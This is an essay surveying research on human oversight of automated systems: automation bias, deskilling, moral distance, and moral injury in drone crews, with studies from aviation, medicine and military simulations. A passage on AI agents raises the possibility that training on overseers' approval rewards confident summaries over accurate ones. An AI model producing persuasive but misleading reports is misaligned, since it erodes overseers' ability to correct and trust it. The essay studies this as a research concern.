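People can also distrust a machine that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification. They believed their ship was under attack, and their fear may have prevented automation bias only by causing the opposite mistake.

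### Bainbridge's irony

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined how automation affects the people who run industrial plants. Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable. They then leave those operators the tasks they could not automate, including taking over when the machine fails. Taking over requires skill, but automation has removed the practice that maintains it.

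An operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter or half an hour before their shifts to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from an automated system in an emergency has no such opportunity, so automation leaves people least prepared for the rare events that most need them.

Bainbridge suspected that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack them. Vallor's argument about moral skill has the same structure. Bainbridge's version is easier to test, because investigators can measure how well an operator stabilises a reactor more readily than how wisely a supervisor weighs civilian deaths.

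### The moral buffer

In 2004, the engineer Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, introduced the term "moral buffer" for the psychological distance a computer interface can put between people and the consequences of their actions. If a screen presents a target as the software's choice, the person who clicks on it may feel that the machine decided. Cummings compared this with Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which people were more willing to give what they thought were painful electric shocks when they could not see or hear the victim.

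A person with automation bias believes the machine's output is right, whereas someone behind a moral buffer may doubt it but let the machine proceed anyway, because the decision no longer feels like their own. This can happen without physical distance. A nurse at the bedside might feel that the dosing software chose the dose, even though the nurse gave the injection.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver behind the wheel, when it hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to a bicycle to an unknown object, and failed to predict her path. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside crossings.

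The software detected an imminent collision about 1.2 seconds before it happened. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency action because the software produced false alarms, so the alert sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The driver had been looking down towards a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit and killed Herzberg.

The investigators found that the driver had spent about a third of the trip looking away from the road. They concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or hit her less hard. They named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and described it as a typical effect of automation complacency. They also faulted Uber, which had recently reduced the crew of each car from two people to one and rarely checked recordings of its drivers. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years'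 probation.

This overseer shared the risk, even though a pedestrian poses little danger to someone inside a large car. For about a third of the trip, the driver was looking at a phone and could not have seen an oncoming truck either, so she put herself in danger as well as other people.

Drivers of ordinary cars also look at their phones, so we can't tell from one crash how much the automation contributed. But the crash does show that being in danger is not enough to keep an overseer watching. The overseer in the worked example of moral hazard weighs benefits and drawbacks accurately, but a real driver who has completed many uneventful trips may not feel any danger.

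### Pilots and missile crews

Airline pilots risk their own lives on every flight, but they can also stop paying attention. In October 2009, the two pilots of Northwest Airlines Flight 188 flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis, their destination, and did not respond to controllers for over an hour. They told investigators that they had been using their laptops while discussing a new scheduling system. The autopilot kept the aircraft level, and nobody was hurt.

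Air France Flight 447 shows why attention may not be enough when a person suddenly has to take over from a machine. In June 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude, at night, with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft and did not recover in the roughly four minutes before it hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board. Their own lives depended on their judgement, but they had little practice at hand-flying in such conditions. Pilots with more practice might also have failed.

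For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator without the usual automation. The pilots' ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments was mostly intact, although many said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, remembering the next step and recognising a failed instrument. The researchers had no record of how well these pilots had performed years earlier, so they could not measure any decline directly. But if thinking skills do fade faster than handling skills, that is a problem for oversight, which consists almost entirely of thinking.

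Danger may even encourage people to accept a machine's answer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft, killing three people. The automated tracking and identification systems had failed, and the crews normally relied on the automatic settings. In one accident, the system classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew's own radar was a likely target for such a missile, so they had a reason to accept the classification quickly, because they could have been killed if they had waited to check.

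### A drone with one button

Accidents differ in too many ways to show exactly what went wrong with the overseer's judgement. Experiments can keep the danger constant, usually at zero, while varying what the machine does.

In *Don't blame me*, Cedric Faas and colleagues asked 274 people to monitor a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos. Near the end of each video, a sound signalled a problem, such as strong wind or a broken camera, and the screen highlighted the relevant readings. Ten seconds later, the participant saw six possible actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and had seven seconds to choose one. Some participants could choose any of the six. For others, a simulated AI system blocked all but four, two or one.

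Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they knew less about the situation and had done less to cause the crash. They did not hold the system's developer more responsible, so some of the responsibility seemed to go unassigned.

The group with one action also made the most accurate choices, but the design almost guaranteed this. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a companion paper on the same experiment, explains that the action needed to save the drone was always available in the nine rounds that counted towards accuracy. A participant with one button could fail only by not pressing it. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two did not significantly improve accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that a perfect machine can prevent crashes by leaving people no choice, but not that the people judged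 any better.

It also offers only limited support for Cummings's moral buffer. A moral buffer would make people feel less responsible than they are, but a person with one button has less control over the outcome, so feeling less responsible may be accurate. Participants with two available actions had as much reason to feel that the machine had done most of the work, since it had ruled out four of the six possibilities, but they felt about as responsible as those who could choose any action. Each group had only about 70 people, so the researchers could have missed a small difference. Still, an analyst with a real alternative to approval may keep a sense of responsibility even if software has narrowed the options.

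Having a nominal alternative may not be enough. Participants could also reject every action, even when only one was offered, but they did so in fewer than two percent of decisions. Faas and colleagues suggest that refusing was not a meaningful choice because it could not save the drone. Many overseers' power to refuse could be equally meaningless, for example if a rejected target returns to the queue an hour later.

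In the companion paper, participants with one action felt less autonomous and considered the task less meaningful than those with two or six. These differences grew during the experiment, although motivation did not differ. Among participants who had a choice, accuracy was about five percentage points higher for each extra point of felt autonomy on a seven-point scale. But participants learned after every video whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel autonomous, rather than the reverse. The experiment lasted about 40 minutes, used no real drone and put nobody at risk of injury.

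### Changing one's mind about killing

Deference is easier to see when the advice is worthless. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had 135 people take part in a simulated drone operation, after reminding them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for 0.65 seconds. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

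The robot agreed or disagreed at random. Participants almost always kept their answer when it agreed, but reversed it 58.3 percent of the time when it disagreed. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but their accuracy fell to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed, only slightly better than chance.

Participants had some sense of when they might be wrong. If their first answers were about as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were overall, these figures imply that participants abandoned about 72 percent of their wrong answers and about 53 percent of their correct ones. Those who changed their minds had also been less confident to begin with. But participants deferred to the robot so often that its advice still did more harm than good.

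Whether the participants trusted the robot too much depends on what they could have known. The robot told them it was fallible, but nobody told them its advice was random, and they got no feedback that would have revealed this. If someone reasonably believes an adviser is as accurate as they are, then when the two disagree, each is about equally likely to be right, so changing their answer half the time is no worse than keeping it. The experiment compared different forms of robot but had no human adviser, so people might have deferred just as much to a confident colleague.

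Participants who first identified a target as civilian were less likely to change their answer than those who first saw an enemy. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that people were reluctant to kill even in a simulation. They seem to have retained some concern for the victims while letting useless advice impair their judgement. The automation argument predicts this, but nobody was in danger, so the experiment can't show whether danger would have made participants more independent.

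### Whether expertise protects people

Horowitz and Kahn tested whether people who know more about AI defer to it less. Their 9,000 participants, from nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They had seven or ten seconds, and the pictures hid some of the features. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

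Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20 percent of the algorithm's recommendations, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more experience and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A brief introduction to AI might therefore make overseers more trusting than no introduction.

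These figures measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often it misled them, because changing an answer is right when the advice is correct. Participants also changed their answers more often for a human analyst than for an algorithm when told the adviser had been extensively tested. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a general readiness to believe anyone who seems competent.

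Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. According to the paper's summary tables, the cadets changed their answers in 14 percent of trials, against 23 percent for the public. A separate comparison in the paper gives 6.5 and 11.6 percent, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but the cadets changed their answers much less often in both.

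The cadets also responded more than the public to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers after 8.5 percent of recommendations from a well-tested adviser and 4.6 percent from one still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may be the reason.

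A simpler possible explanation is that the cadets resisted bad advice mainly because they were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, they identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 percent. There were only two possible answers, so the public did about as well as someone guessing. The better people are at a task, the more reason they have to trust their own judgement over advice. This explanation would support Bainbridge's view that overseers need to be able to do the work themselves, and would provide less evidence about the value of courses on AI.

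People may be more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, several participants who received advice from a robot doubted that it understood morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following the advice blindly, though people who defer to a machine may not notice or admit that they do. But a machine can settle a moral question without appearing to give moral advice. Someone who would never let software decide whether a civilian may be killed might still believe it when it reports that the person on the screen is a fighter.

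### Doctors who got used to AI

These experiments lasted minutes, whereas Bainbridge and Vallor worry about what happens over months or years. The best-known recent evidence on lasting effects comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced software to highlight possible growths on the video during bowel examinations. They examined how well doctors performed without the software once they were used to it.

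The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 unassisted examinations from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of patients before and 22.4 percent afterwards. The drop of 6 percentage points had a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 examinations.

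The doctors were physically safe and close to their patients throughout, so a change in danger or distance cannot explain the drop. That makes the study more useful for this debate than many military cases.

The study's main weakness is that nobody randomly chose which doctors would become used to AI. Other things may have changed when the software arrived. The number of colonoscopies, including AI-assisted ones, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The patients examined later may also have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a decline, but they could not adjust for everything.

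Even if the software caused the decline, the doctors had not necessarily lost any skill. They might have searched less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out, and might have recovered after a few weeks without it. Three months is also a short time to forget something practised thousands of times. A study that removed the software and followed the same doctors for a year could distinguish a habit from a lasting loss of skill, though neither would be moral deskilling.

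### Agents that outpace their overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents combine most of these problems. A user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Users therefore take shortcuts. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They had taken little part in the work, so they then found it hard to correct even simple problems.

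Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that Bainbridge's control rooms did not have. Developers often use people's approval as a signal for training new models. A tired overseer may approve a plan because its summary is confident and easy to skim. If developers train on that approval, they may reward confident summaries over accurate ones, which would make the next system harder to oversee. The lapse would then affect people who had never worked with that overseer. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility and do not claim to have observed it.

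Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will learn to use agents sensibly, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions as they unfold, and that agents are changing too fast for users to catch up. The second is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that good tools help, but point out that explanations can be wrong and can anchor users' judgement. The third is that well-aligned systems will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such systems.

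The reply about adaptation is weaker than it looks, because people can still learn general habits, such as distrusting a fluent summary, even when change is faster. The evidence of lasting harm is also thin. Much of it is developers' reports of their own experience. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but writing an essay is not the same as supervising an agent. There is better evidence that people become tired and inattentive while overseeing agents than that the work does lasting harm to their thinking.

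### Responsibility to people

The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks the debate about military AI has taken too technical a view of the overseer's role. In *On the new demise of ethics* (2025), she argues that ethics is disappearing from war as armed forces become able to inflict large-scale violence at machine speed. She develops the point about responsibility in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, a September 2026 essay in *Ethics & International Affairs*.

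Schwarz traces "responsibility" to the Latin for pledging something in return. On this view, being responsible means answering to other people, which requires thinking of the people a strike affects as human beings and not as data points. Work on "responsible AI" is mostly about whether a system complies with the law and how designers can build responsibility into it. She considers that work important but insufficient, because an action can be lawful and still wrong.

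Schwarz describes a failure that accuracy tests would miss. An analyst could catch every error in a list of targets but never think about the people who live near the targets. This analyst would do very well in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, but by Schwarz's standard is not acting responsibly, and might never ask whether the list should exist.

It is less clear that automation causes this. A clerk with a paper list could also treat people as entries, and officials organised earlier atrocities from their desks without software. Schwarz's concern with speed fits the automation argument, since someone with ten seconds per target has no time to imagine the target's family, but her concern with abstraction fits the argument about moral distance equally well. Her essay therefore can't show whether an overseer would regain a sense of responsibility by working more slowly, by seeing the people affected,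 or only by doing both.

### Whether safety makes automation worse

Critics of remote oversight can accept everything that automation researchers have found and still argue that safety does harm, because safety and automation reinforce each other. A bored overseer has less reason to fight the boredom when their own life is not at risk. Automation also makes it practical to move people out of danger, and from a distance they may depend on the machine's description of a scene they could otherwise have seen for themselves.

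The Tempe crash shows that danger can fail to keep someone attentive, but one crash cannot show that danger never helps.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that overseers miss the following percentages of serious errors:

| | Overseer in danger | Overseer safe |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer decides without a machine | 10 | 12 |
| Overseer reviews a machine's decision | 20 | 35 |

Safety adds only 2 percentage points to the share of errors people miss when they decide for themselves, and reviewing a machine adds 10 points when they are in danger. If the two effects were independent, safe overseers of a machine would miss 22 percent of errors. They miss 35 percent, and the extra 13 points come from the combination. A researcher who studied only Reaper crews making their own decisions would conclude that safety hardly matters, although it adds 15 points when people review a machine.

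None of the experiments described here could detect such a pattern, because none varied danger. Researchers would have to assign people at random to all four conditions to find it. They cannot ethically threaten participants with death, but they could use mild electric shocks on those who consent.

A shock for every missed error would combine fear with an incentive to check, so the experiment needs three groups. One should receive shocks for its mistakes, another the same number at random, and the third none. If only the group shocked for mistakes became more careful, the cause would be the incentive, and a fine might work as well as danger. If the group shocked at random also improved, fear itself would be sharpening attention. If that group got worse, the result would support Arkin's claim that fear distorts judgement.

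The sessions would have to last much longer than the ten short videos in the drone experiment, since vigilance can take half an hour to fall. Researchers should also record whether participants notice morally important details, as well as whether they catch the machine's errors. For example, they could include a child at the edge of the picture, without asking participants to look for one, and see who mentions it. That would help distinguish people who have stopped paying attention altogether from people who check the machine carefully but no longer notice what matters morally.

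Self-driving cars allow a more realistic test. Researchers could seat one supervisor in the back of a moving test car, behind a partition, and another in an office. Both would watch the same video and have the same brake button, while a safety driver in front protected everyone on the road. The shared video would separate the effect of danger from the effect of seeing the road directly, which safety drivers normally do and remote supervisors can't. Only the supervisor in the car would feel it move, so a third might watch from a moving simulator to control for motion. If the supervisor in the real car were no quicker to notice the software's mistakes, it would be hard to argue that danger keeps overseers attentive.

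## Evidence on distance, danger and moral concern

Psychologists can move participants away from a victim much more easily than they can put them in danger. Most experiments relevant to remote oversight therefore test moral distance and keep all participants equally safe. Studies of drone crews come closer to real oversight, but these crews differ from other fighters in many ways besides their safety.

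*Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* quotes the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman on distance and cruelty. Bauman claimed that people find it hard to hurt someone they can touch, easier to hurt someone they see only from afar, easier still to hurt someone they only hear, and quite easy to be cruel to someone they neither see nor hear. If Bauman is right, what an overseer perceives matters more than physical distance.

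Stanley Milgram found partial support for this in 1965, when he varied the victim's position in his obedience experiments. When the victim was in another room and participants heard only his pounding on the wall, 26 of 40 continued to the highest shock. When they could hear his voice, 25 of 40 did. The number fell to 16 when he sat in the same room, and to 12 when participants had to force his hand onto a metal plate. The participants were never in danger, so their safety cannot explain the differences.

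### Killing ladybugs by video

Abraham Rutchick and colleagues tested remote killing in *Technologically facilitated remoteness increases killing behavior* (2017). According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, they told 317 students that they were testing a machine that ground up ladybugs. The machine was harmless. Each student received ten ladybugs in plastic capsules and had to kill at least two, but could kill all ten.

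CSUN Today's *It Is Psychologically Easier to Kill from a Distance* (2017) describes an experiment in which students operated a machine that killed ladybugs. Some sat two feet from the machine, while others operated it from another room and watched and heard it over a video link. Those in the same room killed fewer ladybugs. Among the remote students, it made little difference whether they believed the machine was in California, where they were, or thousands of miles away in Virginia.

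Katz, McManus and colleagues (2026), in *Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing*, repeated the experiment with Rutchick and got a different result. They analysed 205 students after excluding ten who did not believe they were killing anything. Remote students killed an average of 4.96 ladybugs beyond the required two, and students beside the machine killed 4.37, a difference that was not statistically significant. The figures are compatible with remote students killing anywhere from about 0.3 fewer ladybugs to about 1.5 more, on average.

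The remote students did feel less bad about the task. They averaged 5.06 on a nine-point scale that combined how troubled and upset they were with how little they had enjoyed it, while those in the same room averaged 5.91. This small to medium effect was statistically significant. In the 2017 experiment, remoteness had significantly affected killing but not negative feelings. Both effects were in the same direction in the two experiments, but each was significant in only one.

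Katz and colleagues also looked for the reason. Remote students felt further from the machine and the insects, and students who felt further away reported milder emotions. Remote students did not find the task significantly less vivid or think about it more abstractly. Students with milder emotions also killed more, which suggests that bad feelings restrain killing. But the students described their feelings afterwards, so those who had killed many ladybugs may have played down how bad they felt.

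Feelings and behaviour do not always change together. In *Close to me but unreachable*, a plexiglass barrier between participants and a screen reduced activity in brain areas that help regulate interaction with other people, but did not change how participants performed. An overseer who feels less might still check just as carefully out of habit or duty.

Killing a ladybug is also a weak substitute for killing a person. It has one advantage over Milgram's shocks, which is that death is irreversible. But *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* notes that killing a bug is probably less distressing than torturing a person, and that people consider harm to animals more permissible. The students also did not have to decide whether a ladybug was a legitimate target, so the experiments cannot show whether remoteness makes people worse at identifying legitimate targets.

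### Advice, dilemmas and the duty to help

In *Making Decisions From a Distance* (Lee, Fruchter and Dabbish, 2015), participants gave medical advice, either face to face or by video, to a young woman who was secretly working for the researchers. She asked whether to add a drug to her allergy treatment. The drug had an 85 percent chance of giving her two more symptom-free years and a 15 percent chance of taking two away. She also asked whether to have a painful treatment that would almost certainly work, or a painless one after which her condition had a 20 to 25 percent chance of returning.

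Video made no overall difference to the advice. The researchers then separated participants who defined themselves mainly through their relationships from those who defined themselves mainly through their own achievements and qualities. Only the relationship-focused group advised differently by video.

| Participants and their advice | Face to face | By video |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship-minded: take the riskier drug | 66% | 100% |
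| Relationship-minded: have the painful treatment | 44% | 91% |
| Independent-minded: take the riskier drug | 66% | 47% |
| Independent-minded: have the painful treatment | 91% | 84% |

These percentages are weak evidence. The researchers began with 74 people but excluded those who suspected the woman or failed an attention check. That left 46, or about 11 or 12 for each combination of personality and medium. They also measured many other things, which made it more likely that some difference would appear by chance.

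Even if the difference is real, it does not show worse judgement. The riskier drug would give the woman an average of 1.4 extra years without symptoms, so recommending it may have been good advice. Lee and colleagues treat recommending the painful option as a sign of dehumanisation, but a caring friend might recommend it to spare her a second treatment. Participants on video also reported putting slightly more effort into evaluating her situation, whereas the moral-hazard argument would predict less effort if distance made people careless.

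Sacrificial dilemmas raise a similar problem. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway train will kill five people unless the participant sacrifices one. *The closer you are, the more it hurts* (Alfeo, Curci and Lanciano, 2026) presented versions of this dilemma as interactive videos. According to *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026), the 261 people in the first study could push the victim, use a gun or pull a lever that opened a trapdoor. People were less willing to sacrifice the victim when they had to get closer, and they reported stronger guilt, shame and regret.

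Pushing someone differs from pulling a lever in more than distance, so a second study, with 46 people, used only a lever and varied how far away the victim appeared in the video. Alfeo and colleagues conclude that large differences in perceived distance affect people's choices but small ones do not. Someone who sacrifices one stranger to save five may care less about that stranger, but may also be thinking more clearly about the number of lives saved. In war, a commander willing to make such a sacrifice could be better able to stop a massacre, or could accept too many civilian deaths.

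Other results do not fit the same pattern. Migliore, D'Aurizio and Curcio (2018), in *Moral Judgment and Empathic/Deontological Guilt*, found that people more often chose to save the greater number when a dilemma placed them physically close to the potential victims. They also took longer to read those dilemmas. The effect may depend on who is close, since being near the larger group could matter as much as being near the single person.

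In five experiments, Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann found that distance from a victim had no effect on how strongly people felt obliged to help, once it was separated from other factors that usually accompany it (*Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation*, 2013). They pointed out that people near a victim usually have more direct information, can help more effectively and are more likely to belong to the same group.

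A drone pilot with a clear picture and the power to stop a strike has both information and influence, so this result suggests that distance alone should not weaken the pilot's sense of duty. An analyst who receives a building's coordinates and one line of explanation lacks much of the information, and would still lack it in an office next door to the building. But the participants judged imaginary cases, and people who recognise a duty do not always carry it out.

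*Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions* (Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2023) supports the same interpretation. It reports an experiment in which people behaved more selfishly towards others whose appearance was blurred by a filter. Blurring can make people harder to see without making them more distant. If this finding carries over to oversight, giving overseers a clearer picture might increase their moral concern more than moving them closer would.

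### Distress among drone crews

Health records suggest that remote killing troubles drone pilots, which would be surprising if it felt like a video game. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the records of 709 drone pilots in the US Air Force with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. Between 2003 and 2011, drone pilots had 25 new mental health diagnoses or episodes of counselling per 1,000 pilots a year, against 15.9 for the others. After the researchers adjusted for age, length of service, number of deployments and earlier problems, the gap shrank to about 10 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

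Wayne Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 drone operators about post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition that can follow exposure to death or serious danger. Enemark writes in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* that 4.3 percent reported PTSD symptoms, compared with 10 to 18 percent of military personnel returning from deployment. Comparing drone operators with pilots of crewed aircraft suggests a different conclusion, mainly because those pilots were rarely shot down over Iraq and Afghanistan, while many returning soldiers had been under fire. The soldiers' higher rate may show that danger is traumatic, and does not necessarily mean that drone operators cared less about killing.

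Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, cites a review by Rajiv Saini and colleagues which claims that studies have consistently found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews than in crews of ordinary aircraft. Otto and Webber's unadjusted figures would fit this claim, but their adjusted figures do not, so the findings have not been consistent.

The distress may also have little to do with killing. In another survey published in 2014, Chappelle and colleagues asked 1,094 members of Predator and Reaper crews what caused them stress. They mainly cited understaffing, extra administrative duties, rotating shifts and long hours. About 11 percent reported high distress, but fewer than 2 percent reported high levels of PTSD symptoms. Night shifts can also exhaust nurses and factory workers, so general distress is poor evidence of concern for the people on the screen.

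The crews' answers don't rule out killing as a cause of their distress, because people may find it easier to complain about their shifts than about a death. Chappelle's team suggested in related work that firing weapons and watching combat live might be highly stressful. A better test would compare crews who carry out strikes with crews who work the same shifts on unarmed surveillance flights. If both groups were equally distressed, the hours would be the more likely cause.

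Selection could hide harm in any of these surveys. Air forces choose and train drone operators, and those who find the work unbearable may leave. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 operators develop serious symptoms and 60 of them leave before a survey. Researchers would then find symptoms in 40 of the remaining 940, or 4.3 percent, although the work had harmed 10 percent of the original group. If those who left were also the most troubled by killing, the remaining crews would care less on average even if the work had changed nobody's character.

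### Moral injury

Moral injury is lasting distress from having done, allowed or witnessed something one believes to be wrong. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay developed the idea from his work with Vietnam veterans, because he thought PTSD did not explain all their suffering. Enemark describes PTSD as the effect of fear for one's own life, and moral injury as shame and guilt about harm to others. A person in a safe position could therefore have a low risk of PTSD but a high risk of moral injury.

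This distinction is useful but slightly too simple, because psychiatrists can also diagnose PTSD in people who have witnessed death without being in danger. Katz and colleagues note that the diagnosis generally excludes trauma witnessed through electronic media, but the American Psychiatric Association's manual makes an exception for exposure at work, which would cover drone crews.

Enemark gives three reasons why drone operators might suffer moral injury. Many soldiers feel that killing is permissible because they also risk being killed, but drone operators cannot justify themselves this way. Operators also move between killing and family life every day, so home constantly reminds them that killing is normally forbidden. Their cameras show them the target's ordinary life before the strike and the body afterwards.

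Brandon Bryant, who worked the camera on American drones from Nevada between 2007 and 2011, described how he and his colleagues followed five men carrying explosives through Afghanistan, waited until the men were asleep and then killed them. Bryant called his part in it "cowardly murder" and said that he suffered from moral injury. His own safety seems to have added to his guilt.

Enemark expects the risk to be lower when crews support troops in a battle, because the crews can tell themselves that they are saving lives. He expects it to be higher in targeted killings far from any battlefield, where the crew may watch someone for days and nobody is in immediate danger. This prediction is testable, but Enemark aims to draw attention to the risk, not to measure it. He relies on a few public accounts, and former operators who speak to journalists may be more distressed than most.

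His third reason also counters a common argument about physical distance. The military psychologist Dave Grossman held that killing becomes easier as the killer gets further away, and the philosopher Jai Galliott placed drones beyond bombers on Grossman's scale. Enemark replies that distance made killing easier for bomber crews because they could not see their victims, whereas drone crews can. The Ukrainian pilots who watched Ruslan Anitin plead for his life could also see their target, and they felt sorry for him. Enemark's reply is not reassuring about an analyst who approves a list of targets proposed by AI, because the analyst may see less of the victims from a few miles away than a drone crew does from Nevada.

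Moral injury is better evidence of concern than general distress, since a person has to care about right and wrong to feel guilty. But it is weak evidence of how well someone judged at the time of the decision. A person may grieve for years over a strike they approved after a careless check, or feel little distress after checking carefully and preventing a mistake. People may also misremember how distressed they were. Choi, McManus and colleagues (2017) surveyed participants several weeks after an insect-killing experiment and found that they recalled killing fewer insects and feeling more troubled than they actually had.

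Distress may also damage an overseer's later decisions. The symptoms Alexander lists include anger, mistrust of other people and substance abuse, any of which could make it harder to examine a target. A guilty overseer might become more careful for a time, then numb, and eventually leave the job. Employers should therefore not take overseers' suffering as a sign that oversight is working.

### Injury or deskilling

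Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar (2022), in *A Taste of Armageddon*, use virtue ethics to consider the proposal that armies spare soldiers moral injury by having machines do the killing. They treat moral injury as a deterioration of character, which just institutions have a duty to prevent. But replacing soldiers with machines could cause moral deskilling, which also damages character. Someone who saw moral injury as a purely medical problem would miss this trade-off.

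A former drone operator who now supervises a machine that decides when to fire may have fewer painful memories. If Vallor is right, the operator may also get less practice in deciding when to hold fire. Leaving these decisions to people preserves that practice but risks psychological injury. Shorter shifts or better care afterwards might reduce the injury without removing the practice, so the trade-off may be less severe for crews than for an army that has to choose between soldiers and machines.

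Calling moral injury a deterioration of character can also be misleading, because someone who feels terrible after a wrongful killing has a working conscience and is hardly in worse moral health than someone who feels nothing. The account is most convincing when guilt later turns into bitterness or indifference.

### Whether operators become detached or enmeshed

Alexander, a US Navy officer, doubts that autonomous weapons would spare their operators moral injury. He argues that a person who works with such a weapon may become morally "enmeshed" with it and feel responsible for what it does, even when the machine chose the target. He criticises Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar for assuming that machines would reduce moral injury, although they pose this as a question and also warn about deskilling.

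Alexander draws on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that people and their tools act together. When a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, Latour credits the act to the two together. Alexander suggests that an operator and a weapon could form a similar unit, and compares the operator to a Marine who fires a rifle and feels responsible for where the bullet goes. But Latour's idea describes action and does not predict who will feel guilty. A Marine also chooses when to pull the trigger, whereas the operator of an autonomous weapon may not choose the target or the moment.

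Alexander's evidence about robots is more concrete. Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan who used robots to dispose of bombs named them and sometimes held funerals for them. Some asked engineers to repair a damaged robot without replacing its parts, so that it would remain the same robot. A few risked their lives to protect one. These soldiers clearly became attached to their robots, but those robots saved their lives. Affection for a robot is different from concern for the people a robot kills, and it might even make an operator slower to suspect the robot of a mistake.

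He also borrows a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful truck driver hits a child who suddenly runs into the road. Most people would expect the driver to feel deep regret, and would think less of him if he felt none. An operator whose weapon killed a child might feel the same regret. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, because the operator launched the weapon in the same way that the driver drove the truck.

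The experiment with the simulated delivery drone gives a reason for doubt, because participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash. Nobody was hurt in that simulation, so a real death might produce much stronger feelings. Alexander acknowledges that his argument is theoretical, and that the only data on emerging military technology and moral distress come from drone crews, who still decide whether to fire.

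The same person could also experience detachment and enmeshment at different times. Alexander quotes the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who observed that many troops who fight from a distance feel detached and may not come to terms with their actions until long after their service. Such an operator might suffer greatly in retirement, but the regret would come too late to make them look more closely at a target.

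### Studies that vary danger

Drone pilots are in somewhat less danger than pilots of crewed aircraft, but the two groups also differ in their distance from the target, their view of the victim, their hours and whether they go home at night. Otto and Webber compared the groups' mental health diagnoses, which don't show whether a pilot noticed a child near a target. Their comparison is therefore evidence that safety does not protect people from distress, but it provides very little evidence on whether safety weakens attention.

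In *Help or Flight?* (2020), by Joana Vieira and colleagues, participants could help another person avoid an electric shock at the risk of receiving one themselves. They were more likely to help when the threat was imminent than when it was further off. This counts against the simple view that fear makes people selfish, and gives some support to the view that shared danger strengthens concern for others.

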